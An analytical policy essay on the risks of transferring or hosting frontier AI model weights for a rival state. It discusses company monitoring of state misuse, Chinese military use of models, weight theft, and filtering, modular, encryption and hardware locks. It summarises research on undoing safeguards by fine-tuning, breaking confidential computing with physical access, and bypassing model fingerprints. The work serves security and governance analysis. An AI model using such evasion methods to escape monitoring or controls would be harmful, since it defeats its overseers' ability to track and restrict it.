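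OpenAI has published several cases in 2026, mostly about propaganda. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which OpenAI published in October, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one. OpenAI closed the accounts behind both, but the Iranian operators had already placed almost 100 articles under false names. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them producing the propaganda itself. Local researchers, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, wrote much of what the campaign's fake research centre published, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI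 says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

The location check failed and OpenAI saw only part of the campaign, but that part included what the operators told their boss. Stored requests can also lead investigators to activity that doesn't involve AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts uncovered a self-described expert community with a website full of copied academic work.

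These reports come from the companies themselves, which benefit from showing that their monitoring works. The reports cover only the misuse the companies found, and nobody knows how much they missed. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that Chinese developers collected the outputs of American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, so people can evidently use a model heavily under false identities.

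A hosting agreement with a state would avoid some of this trouble, because the leader would know who its customer was. But acting on what it found would be harder for the leader than for a company, which can close a stranger's account without explanation. Suspending a rival government's access would mean withdrawing from part of a settlement.

After a transfer, the leader could no longer see even part of how the model is used, or suspend access to it. OpenAI made this point in a 2024 comment to the US government that NTIA quotes. OpenAI and Microsoft had cut off state hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

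### How many copies could the recipient run?

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each, but the download is 1.56 terabytes. The dimensions on Moonshot AI's model card account for the difference. The model has 896 small expert networks in each of 92 layers, and each expert has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 weights, or about 33 million. Together, the experts have 2.72 trillion weights, which take up 1.36 terabytes at four bits each. The storage format adds one byte for every 32 of these weights to set their scale, or another 0.09 terabytes. This leaves about 0.11 terabytes for the rest of the model, enough for 57 billion weights at two bytes each. The total is 2.78 trillion weights, which agrees with Moonshot's figure.

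To run the model at a useful speed, a server has to keep the weights in its chips' fast memory, with room left for the text each user is working on.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Fewest chips that could hold the weights | Chips needed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 9 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 |
| Huawei 910C | 128 GB | 13 | probably 16 |

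Chips usually come in servers of eight, so the last column is in multiples of eight. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans AI, a company that hosts the model, puts the memory of one B300 server at 2,304 gigabytes. The model fits on that server with little memory to spare, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Eight B200s have only 1,440 gigabytes, so the model needs two B200 servers. The Huawei figure is an estimate from memory size alone. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips to serve many users efficiently.

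One technician could copy the file onto a thousand hard drives in a few weeks, but running a thousand copies at once would take 8,000 B300 GPUs or 16,000 B200s. Even Moonshot, which had the weights to its own model, Kimi K3, ran short of computing capacity. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because demand had overwhelmed that capacity.

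How much the shortage of chips matters depends on the use. The cloud company Lambda ran Kimi K3 on two servers with 16 B200 chips in total. They handled 32 requests at a time at about nine tokens a second each, or about 298 tokens a second overall. That is about 26 million tokens a day, or some 12,600 answers of about 1,500 words, which would be plenty for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory. Two such servers would be hard to find, because each server uses only about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen American homes.

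Watching a population takes far more hardware. To have the model read 1,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 100 million people, a security ministry would need about 780 setups like Lambda's, with more than 12,000 chips in total. Lambda's setup read and wrote a combined 1,492 tokens a second, or 129 million a day. The estimate of 780 setups is probably too high. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* gives a rate per B200 on coding work that is more than 40 times Lambda's, though the two tests may not count tokens in the same way. A ministry could also have a small model read everything and pass only suspicious messages to the large one.

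China's Horinger data centre has an estimated 105,000 Huawei 910C chips and could hold about 6,500 copies of the model if it did nothing else. Under a hosting agreement, the leader would decide how many copies run, but after a transfer that number depends on the recipient's chip supply, which can grow without the leader's consent.

### Evidence of military use

Most of the public evidence concerns China, and much of it comes from American politicians and think tanks that want tighter controls. It clearly shows that the Chinese military wants to run AI models privately, but what the military has done with them is much less clear.

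The best-known early case involved Meta's Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, to help gather intelligence and make operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not detect or stop it. Outsiders learned of the work because the researchers published a paper about it. The paper describes an experiment with a small model that was already outdated, and nobody has shown that a military unit used ChatBIT.

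Later papers describe more ambitious work. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers at the army's National University of Defence Technology had shrunk an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video after losing its radio link. Others had tested a target-recognition model in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Much of the review drew on Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. Published papers are good evidence of what military scientists are trying, but armies don't usually publish what they have deployed.

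Purchasing records come closer to showing actual use. A November 2026 report on Chinese models by John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, cites Chinese military procurement notices, which the news agency IANS summarises in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The report followed a seven-month inquiry that focused on American companies' use of the models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In October 2024 the military wanted to run models from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, on an office network. A notice from July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where staff practise on computer systems, and asked for support with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another, from May, required four families of Chinese models to work on an internal network with no internet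 connection.

The notices show only what the military planned to acquire. As IANS points out, the committees named no real operation in which Chinese forces had used DeepSeek.

The report's annex on Zhipu relies more on inference. It says that people associated with a bureau of the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include cyber espionage. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but do not say what the visitors discussed. The report also has a classified annex, so the chairmen may know more than they have published.

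CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system that uses DeepSeek. The chairmen also mention an attack on several South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model, but that does not show that it was a military operation.

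All of this evidence concerns models that China already had or could download. It supports the prediction that the army would want an American frontier model on its own networks, where the leader could not see what it did.

### Where the weights could go next

After a transfer, the weights are no more secure than the least careful organisation that holds them. The recipient's need for chips increases the risk of theft, because every data centre that runs the model needs its own copy. Suppose each of 50 holders independently has a 2% chance of having the file stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is then 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. The recipient could keep the model at a few well-guarded sites, but then it could use only the chips at those sites.

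The recipient might also share the weights deliberately. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing a model lets its developer benefit from computing capacity that other companies have built. Similarly, a state short of chips could privately give an ally the weights in return for time on the ally's machines. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A government with a secret advantage would have good reason not to share it, but its successor might decide to.

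The leader might not recognise its own model in a third country. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that anyone can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products, which makes it far harder to trace than equipment.

Nuclear weapons technology has spread from one recipient to the next in this way. The Soviet Union helped China build a bomb. According to American officials, China then gave Pakistan a tested warhead design in the early 1980s. The smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold a Chinese design to Libya, which surrendered the papers in 2004. Libya had not come close to building the weapon because it lacked the material and the skills. A third country that obtained a frontier model's weights would need only chips and a few competent engineers to use them.

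### Would a rival put its secrets on a monitored service?

Monitoring may be worth little, since no competent intelligence service would type its secrets into a foreign company's system. The Chinese military papers partly support this. Researchers in Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, judged outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and designed that model to run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI could at most have seen the code and the summaries, not what the army did with the finished model.

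State operators have nonetheless used monitored services for sensitive work, as the 2025 espionage campaign and the Russian reports show. NTIA concluded from the earlier hacking cases that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones were available. But those operators posed as ordinary customers and hoped to go unnoticed. A government with a formal hosting agreement would know that the leader was monitoring its use, and would probably use the model for little besides routine office work and civilian science.

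The sceptic is therefore mostly right about what the leader would see. Hosting still restricts the rival, because for each secret task it must either expose the work to the leader or use a weaker model of its own. If it receives the weights, it can use the leader's model for secret tasks too.

The value of that restriction depends on how much weaker the rival's own models are, and in hacking the gap has been shrinking. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September 2026 and found that it could build complete attack programs on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April, allowing only selected organisations to use it. By September, Chinese hackers could therefore use a similar capability in private. American companies have released stronger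 models since, so withholding those models' weights still denies a rival some capabilities, though in hacking perhaps only for a few months at a time.

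## Can weights be handed over in a form that keeps some control?

A leader handing over a model could leave dangerous knowledge out of it, lock the file so that it runs only on approved chips, or mark the copy and send inspectors to the buildings that hold it. A state with physical control of the machines, expert staff and years to work could probably defeat all of these measures. Leaving out dangerous knowledge would slow the state down in a narrow field such as virology. Today's locks fail against someone with physical access to the hardware, and marks and inspections can reveal a breach but can't reverse it.

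### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can't reliably erase a subject from a finished model, so in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving one out of the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons.

The researchers started with a list of technical terms and dropped every pre-training document that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the total. This crude rule also removes harmless science, so for one version they had a small language model check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and keep those it classified as safe. This cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

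O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on virology and related subjects, as harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one, and they did no better than chance on a harder version that hid the alternatives. Their general knowledge did not suffer.

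The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge either, but it quickly broke the safeguards added to the other models.

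A state could go much further than this test did. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They expect good data to be harder to get, and note that the documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, a small sum for a state. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

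Much of the missing text is also easy to find, because it comes from the public web. Suppose the leader filters out 8% of the text for a model that would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A recipient that collected the same documents and continued pre-training on them would need about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. China's Horinger data centre could supply that in three or four days if its chips ran at a little over a third of their theoretical speed. A model may learn a subject less well late in training than from the start, but even ten passes over the documents would take about five weeks.

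The recipient may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it to answer well. A ministry could connect the model to its own library in the same way. An extra safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of forbidden subjects, stopped the models from using supplied passages, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

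### Putting the knowledge in removable modules

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of gaps. A leader that wanted a full version for its own laboratories and a restricted one for the recipient would have to train two frontier models, which is why Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument". *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that researchers at AE Studio developed with collaborators at Anthropic.

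Their network has a large core and several small modules in each layer, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, training always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the core only some of the time. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore collects in that module. The output of a layer is a simple sum:

output = core(input) + m<sub>1</sub> × module<sub>1</sub>(input) + m<sub>2</sub> × module<sub>2</sub>(input) + …

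Each m is 1 if its module is present and 0 if not. The leader could delete the virology module from the file and hand over the rest.

The main test used a model with 800 million weights. It had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for secret code. Roland and colleagues express the results as a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, its ratio for virology is 0.6. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering the training data, and it needed only one training run instead of the five filtering would have needed.

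The modules did better than filtering when the team labelled only half the training text by subject. The average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for the filtered models, which had learned from the sensitive text that the labels missed. In the modular model, unlabelled virology text apparently still trained mostly the virology module. This advantage would matter for frontier models, because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. A ratio of 0.60 is also less bad than it sounds, since predicting a virology paper depends partly on knowing ordinary English.

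The attempt to restore the deleted knowledge used about half a million tokens per subject, some 600 times fewer than the attempt in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues call this "a limited adversary" and expect partial recovery with more data or computing. The separation improved with model size up to 5 billion weights, the largest they tested, but they don't know whether the improvement would continue to frontier scale or whether the separation would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a product. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei mentioned the work as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

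Modules would also let the leader hand over the core first and release a medical or nuclear-energy module later, if the recipient kept its side of the deal. But a recipient with the right data could train the missing module itself.

### Why general ability can't be filtered out

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for simple tendencies such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. The results also depend on how developers filter, since one attempt for OpenAI's gpt-oss models had little effect. It is an open question whether filtering could remove a model's ability to attack computers without also removing its ability to defend them, because both draw on much the same knowledge.

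The ability to reason, plan and write software is harder still to separate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering succeeds when precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training text. General ability comes from nearly all of the text, so developers can't filter it out by removing a particular set of documents. The leader could train the model less or hand over a smaller one, but either model would be worse at everything, and the recipient would offer less for it.

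Filtering is therefore worth doing if the leader mainly fears that terrorists will steal the weights from the recipient and ask the model about viruses, because a small group has few experts and little data. Filtering hardly helps with the fear that the recipient will overtake the leader in AI research or military planning.

### Can mathematics lock the file?

Ideally, the recipient could run the model on any computer without seeing the weights. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted numbers, with security proofs that rest on standard assumptions. But *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these methods are orders of magnitude slower and costlier than ordinary use. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference describes one of them, homomorphic encryption, as too immature for AI models at the necessary scale.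 For now, a machine has to decrypt the weights to run them.

Faster schemes disguise the weights instead. TaylorMLP, for example, replaces some of the weights with the coefficients of a mathematical series in the published version. Users get the same answers, up to eight times more slowly. The scheme is meant to stop them from recovering the original weights, but its designers offered no proof that it does, and Yang and colleagues recovered original weights from the published version.

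Yang and colleagues propose judging such schemes as a game. An attacker receives the disguised file and tries to reconstruct the weights. The scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance:

Pr[attacker's weights ≈ original weights] ≤ ε

A scheme passes a stricter test if an attacker can't get the model's answers with less computation than the scheme intends. Any scheme that passes this test also passes the simpler one, as long as recovering the weights would take little computation, because an attacker who had them could run the model at full speed. A scheme can pass the simpler test but fail the stricter one, because an attacker might compress the disguised file into a faster model without finding the original weights.

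The stricter definition has to cap the attacker's computing budget, because an attacker with enough computing power could distil the disguised model into a new one. A state might exceed any cap that made sense for a company or a criminal. Even if a scheme were proven to meet the definition, a determined government could therefore still obtain an unlocked model of nearly the same quality.

### Locking the file to approved chips

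Confidential computing relies on the chip to protect the weights while the model runs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explain the parts of such a system. The Google DeepMind paper (2025) notes that the chips contain secret keys that the manufacturer has fused into the hardware. A leader could use them as follows:

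1. The leader encrypts the weights, sends the file to the recipient's data centre and keeps the decryption key at home.
2. The server sets up a sealed-off area that its own operating system can't read. The hardware produces a signed record of the software loaded there.
3. The leader's computer checks the signature and confirms that the software is an approved version.
4. It sends the decryption key to the sealed-off area, where the model then runs.

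The approved software could block fine-tuning, record requests and stop running unless the leader renewed the key every day. Handing over a file locked this way amounts to hosted deployment, because the leader still decides whether the model runs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way for developers to run closed models "on hardware they do not own" without giving up the weights.

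The protection is meant to stop hostile software and prying administrators, not an owner who can physically attack the hardware. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) defeated the protections of current Intel and AMD server chips and bypassed the checks in Nvidia's system. Intel and AMD regard such attacks as out of scope, so their customers have to trust whoever holds the machines. In a transfer to a rival, that is the rival, which the leader doesn't trust. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. According to *CloakLM* (2026), someone with physical access can still recover readable weights from an AI chip's memory.

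*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a stronger safeguard, a sealed enclosure that disables the hardware if someone opens it. The enclosure could hold anything from one chip to a whole rack. In one design, the secret key depends on the enclosure's physical features, so tampering with the enclosure corrupts the key. The enclosure must also let out the large amount of heat that AI chips produce.

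The company Taalas builds a model permanently into the circuits of a chip, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). A leader that supplied such chips would know how many copies the recipient could run, and the recipient couldn't retrain the model in place. But the recipient could still use the chips unseen, and the leader couldn't switch them off. A state with a good chip laboratory might eventually read the weights from the circuits.

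### Has anyone shown this at frontier scale?

Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working on confidential computing for everyday use of their models, but Gekker and colleagues describe the gap between demonstrations and working systems as substantial. The obstacles they list include managing keys at scale and responding to incidents without seeing inside the sealed area. Their priorities include a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which engineers still have to design and build. Some of the team work for a company that sells AI security services, so they gain if others share these priorities.

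RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that engineers could use proven technology to build data centres today that protect models from the most advanced states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. But it requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. On the recipient's territory, the leader could restrict access only as long as the local government allowed it.

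Even data centres at home may not yet be secure enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, and says that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. None of these works reports a test in which a frontier model's weights stayed secret from a state that held the machines.

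### Marking the copy and inspecting the buildings

A leader that can't stop copying may still want to detect it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes watermarks, which a developer puts into a model before release, from fingerprints, which rely on features the model already has. If the leader marked each recipient's copy differently, it could tell which recipient had leaked a copy that turned up in a third country. Fingerprints might show that a supposedly new foreign model was an altered version of the leader's.

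Both methods work less well when someone is trying to hide the model's origin. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning or editing can remove even labelling marks built into the weights. Newer fingerprints compare the internal workings of two models, which may be harder to disguise, but investigators would need access to the inside of the suspect model, and a military laboratory would not give them that access.

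A treaty could require the recipient to let inspectors visit its data centres, count the chips, check which software was running and compare the models there with the leader's original. But inspectors could easily miss one or two servers run by a secret unit. Accounting would not reveal a copied model the way it reveals missing uranium in nuclear inspections, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

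*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that monitoring the use of a model requires monitoring every running copy. It suggests, as one promising remedy, confining the weights to a few sites with security that another country can check and that holds even against insiders. After a transfer, those insiders would include the recipient's government. The paper adds that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve.

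Inspectors can alert other governments when a state ends an arrangement, but they cannot stop it from doing so. In December 2002, North Korea removed the seals and cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency had placed at its Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. The agency knew immediately, but North Korea went on to extract plutonium from fuel that had been under seal, and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The warning gave other governments nearly four years to negotiate or threaten. If a recipient of model weights expelled inspectors from a data centre, it could be using an unlocked model the same day.

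### When does hosting become a transfer?

Hosting the model on the recipient's territory relies on the same locks. Most planning so far has been for friendlier countries. CNAS (2026) considers confidential computing and local data centres appropriate for partner countries' most sensitive work. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

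A host government has a lot of power over a data centre on its territory. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the theft of weights among the risks, along with local laws that could force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. The host could also use the buildings as leverage in a dispute. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the machines' physical safety. A rival host might itself be the attacker, and would have more reason to capture the machines than to destroy them.

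The consequences depend on whether the hardware protection holds and whether the leader notices.

| What the recipient does | What it gets | What the leader knows |
|---|---|---|
| Seizes the building, and the protection holds | Chips and a file it can't read | That it has lost the site |
| Seizes the building, and the protection fails | A working copy | That it has lost the site, but perhaps not the weights |
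| Extracts the weights secretly while the service continues | A working copy and the hosted service | Possibly nothing |

Once the recipient can extract a usable copy whenever it chooses, hosting is in effect a transfer, even if the recipient has not yet done so. The leader's control therefore lasts only as long as the hardware protection holds. Secret extraction is the worst of these outcomes, because the leader would keep making concessions or planning its safety work as if it still controlled the model.

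This risk accumulates over time, even if the leader updates the model. If the recipient had a 20% chance each year of breaking the protection, its chance of doing so within three years would be 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 49%. A weakness in the chips would also expose every later model that the leader loads onto them. The leader would then have to replace the chips as well as the model, and it might not know that it needed to.

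Limits on outgoing data are a good defence against theft over a network. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would keep weights in isolated parts of a single building and cap the data that can leave. The cap can be low because text takes up very little capacity. The two-server setup on which Lambda ran Kimi K3 produced about 298 tokens, or roughly 1.2 kilobytes of text, a second. At that rate, copying out the model's 1.56-terabyte file would take about 41 years. A thousand such setups sharing one connection would need a higher cap, which would let the file leave in about 15 days. These measures would not stop a government that controls the building from carrying out a server or adding its own cable.

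The leader could avoid most of these dangers by keeping the servers at home and giving the recipient remote access. The delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter for most research or office work, but the recipient would have to accept that the leader could cut it off at any time. If the recipient insisted on having the servers in its own country, the leader could put only an older model on them, with the most dangerous knowledge filtered out. To get the full model, the recipient would then have to break the lock and restore the missing knowledge, and by then the leader might have a better model.

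## How much of the leader's safety margin does each kind of access use up?

If the leader hands over the weights of its best model, it loses the whole replacement time, which for China was probably around seven months in late 2026. How much time the leader has left depends mostly on how many more chips it has than the rival. API access and hosted deployment usually use up less of the margin, but a recipient can still train its own models on the hosted model's answers and use it for AI research.

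### A simple model

Suppose the danger lies in a model that nobody has built yet, such as one that could run a whole AI research programme without people. The leader's safety margin then depends on three lengths of time, all in months:

- R, the replacement time, is how long the rival would need to match the leader's present model without a transfer.
- E, the extension time, is how long the rival would need to get from that model to the dangerous one.
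- L is how long the leader would need to get from its present model to the dangerous one at full speed.

Without a transfer, the rival reaches the dangerous level after R + E months. The leader can reach it in L months, so it can spend up to R + E − L months on safety work and still arrive no later than the rival. A transfer removes R, so the rival needs only E months.

margin without a transfer = R + E − L

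margin after a transfer = E − L

The transfer reduces the leader's margin by R months, whatever E and L are. E and L determine whether the leader still has a comfortable amount of time or none. A negative margin means that the rival would arrive first even if the leader did no safety work. If the leader's present model is already dangerous, E and L are both zero, so the margin is R months before the transfer and zero after it.

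The formula assumes that the recipient can use the file on the day it arrives. Installing a frontier model on Huawei chips might take weeks, and the leader would keep those weeks of its margin. The formula also assumes that the leader gives the recipient nothing further and that it would spend the spare months on safety.

A less obvious assumption is that E, the rival's extension time, is the same whenever the rival starts. A rival that had spent seven months catching up would begin the next stage with more chips and seven more months of published research to draw on. If that cut E from 15 months to 13, the transfer would reduce the leader's margin by 5 months instead of 7. But the leader's file may contain design ideas that the rival's own model would lack, which would shorten E after a transfer. R is a reasonable first estimate of the reduction, but could be off by a few months either way.

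### One example, three answers

An online discussion among AI safety researchers about stolen models includes an example that fits this formula. Country X has a model that can do about 90% of the tasks in AI research. X is two steps away from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and each step would take 4 months at full speed, so L is 8 months. Country Y has a fifth as much computing power. Without X's weights, Y would need about 18 months (range 12 to 24) to build an equally good model.

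The example then uses cautious figures, taking the low end of the range for R, 12 months, and only 5 months for E.

without the weights: 12 + 5 − 8 = 9

with the weights: 5 − 8 = −3

On these figures, X has 17 months to do 8 months' work if Y lacks the weights, so it could use more than half its computing for safety and still finish first. If Y has the weights, X finishes second even if it uses none of its computing for safety.

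The 5 months for E do not follow from the rest of the example. If a fifth of the computing means a fifth of the speed, each step takes Y 20 months, or 40 months for both. X's margin after a transfer is then 40 − 8 = 32 months. With R at its central value of 18 months, the margin without a transfer would have been 50 months, so the transfer still shortens it by a year and a half but leaves X more than two and a half years.

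The ranges in the example are also inconsistent. Its most optimistic figure for one step is 1 month on X's chips, or 5 months at a fifth of the speed. Y has two steps to take, so the low end for E should be 10 months, and the margin after a transfer should be 2 months instead of −3. If the steps were that easy, X would finish them in 2 months instead of 8, which would raise its margin to 10 − 2 = 8 months. The negative result comes from assuming that the steps are easy for Y but of average difficulty for X.

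If the rival works k times as slowly as the leader, E is k × L and the margin after a transfer is (k − 1) × L. This margin cannot be negative while the rival is slower. The cautious figures still have some basis, because X doesn't know k. Y may have a secret data centre or a better method, and a government deciding whether to give away a frontier model should allow for that possibility.

### How much slower is a rival with fewer chips?

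A rival with a fifth of the leader's chips is probably less than five times slower at research. Researchers often have to finish one experiment before planning the next, and extra chips don't shorten that sequence much. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing as its Chinese counterpart. If both had equally capable models, this might make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast.

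That figure is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed also rose with the square root of computing at other ratios, which is only a guess, five times the computing would make research about 2.2 times as fast. In the example, Y would then need about 18 months for the two steps, and X's margin after a transfer would be 10 months. That margin could therefore be −3, 10 or 32 months, depending on how much additional computing speeds up research.

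The right chip ratio to use is also uncertain. Parrack puts the American advantage over China as a whole at about 9 to 1, but no country runs all its chips as a single project. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The gap is smaller between other pairs of companies.

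*Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that success depends on how much computing a single project can use. It estimates that Google, probably the American company with the most, had only about 15% of the world's advanced computing, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. The group expected China to be only three to six months behind despite having a fifth as much computing, partly because China could narrow the gap by concentrating its chips better than the United States does.

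A transfer would give China a strong reason to put all its chips into one project, since it would have one excellent model to improve. Suppose it did so while the largest American project used a quarter of America's chips. The American advantage in chips would fall from 9 times to 2.25 times, and by the square-root rule the American project would be only 1.5 times as fast. If L is 8 months, China would need 12 months, leaving a margin of 4 months after a transfer.

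Chips also matter once both sides have equally good models. Parrack points out that the United States could then run about nine times as many copies as China, and could set several AI defenders against every AI attacker. A leader whose models are no longer ahead may therefore still benefit from running more copies, although that helps little against harm that a single copy can cause.

### How far behind is China?

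The most cited estimate of the American lead comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capabilities index. Since 2023 every model at the top of this index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Finke's paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) uses the same figure of about seven months to work out what terms the two countries might accept.

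Newer estimates are similar. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index. A reader replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed that score on April 23, six months earlier. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

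Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7% and described it as largely closed. That figure is consistent with a lag of seven months. Scores near the top of a test can be close together even though the last few points take a long time to gain, so a percentage gap is a poor guide to the lag in months.

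### Why test scores are a poor guide to replacement time

Epoch AI's index measures China's lag as how long ago an American model reached the best Chinese model's current score. This lag equals R, the time China would need to build what the leader has now, only if both sides improve at the same steady speed. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 index points behind the best closed ones, so the frontier was rising by about 2 points a month. A developer improving by only 1 point a month would need eight months to make up those 8 points.

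Public tests also leave out models that companies have not released. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that the theft of these internal models is the real risk to American interests. Giving them away would pose the same risk. If the leader handed over an internal model three months ahead of its best public one, R would be about three months longer than the public gap, unless the rival also had an unreleased model better than its public ones.

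An average across many subjects can hide the gap in the subject that matters most. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models in the July hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI, but the House Homeland Security Committee reports that by September Zhipu's newest model roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview. That was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which gives a measured replacement time for one dangerous ability. The true time is longer, because Anthropic must have had the model for some time before announcing it. The committee concludes that nobody can safely assume a six-month lead in hacking any more.

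Outsiders have replaced a specific model in a few other cases. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies followed with similar models within months, sometimes using several times less computing. Every public release by the leader encourages others to put effort into copying it, because it shows them that the approach works.

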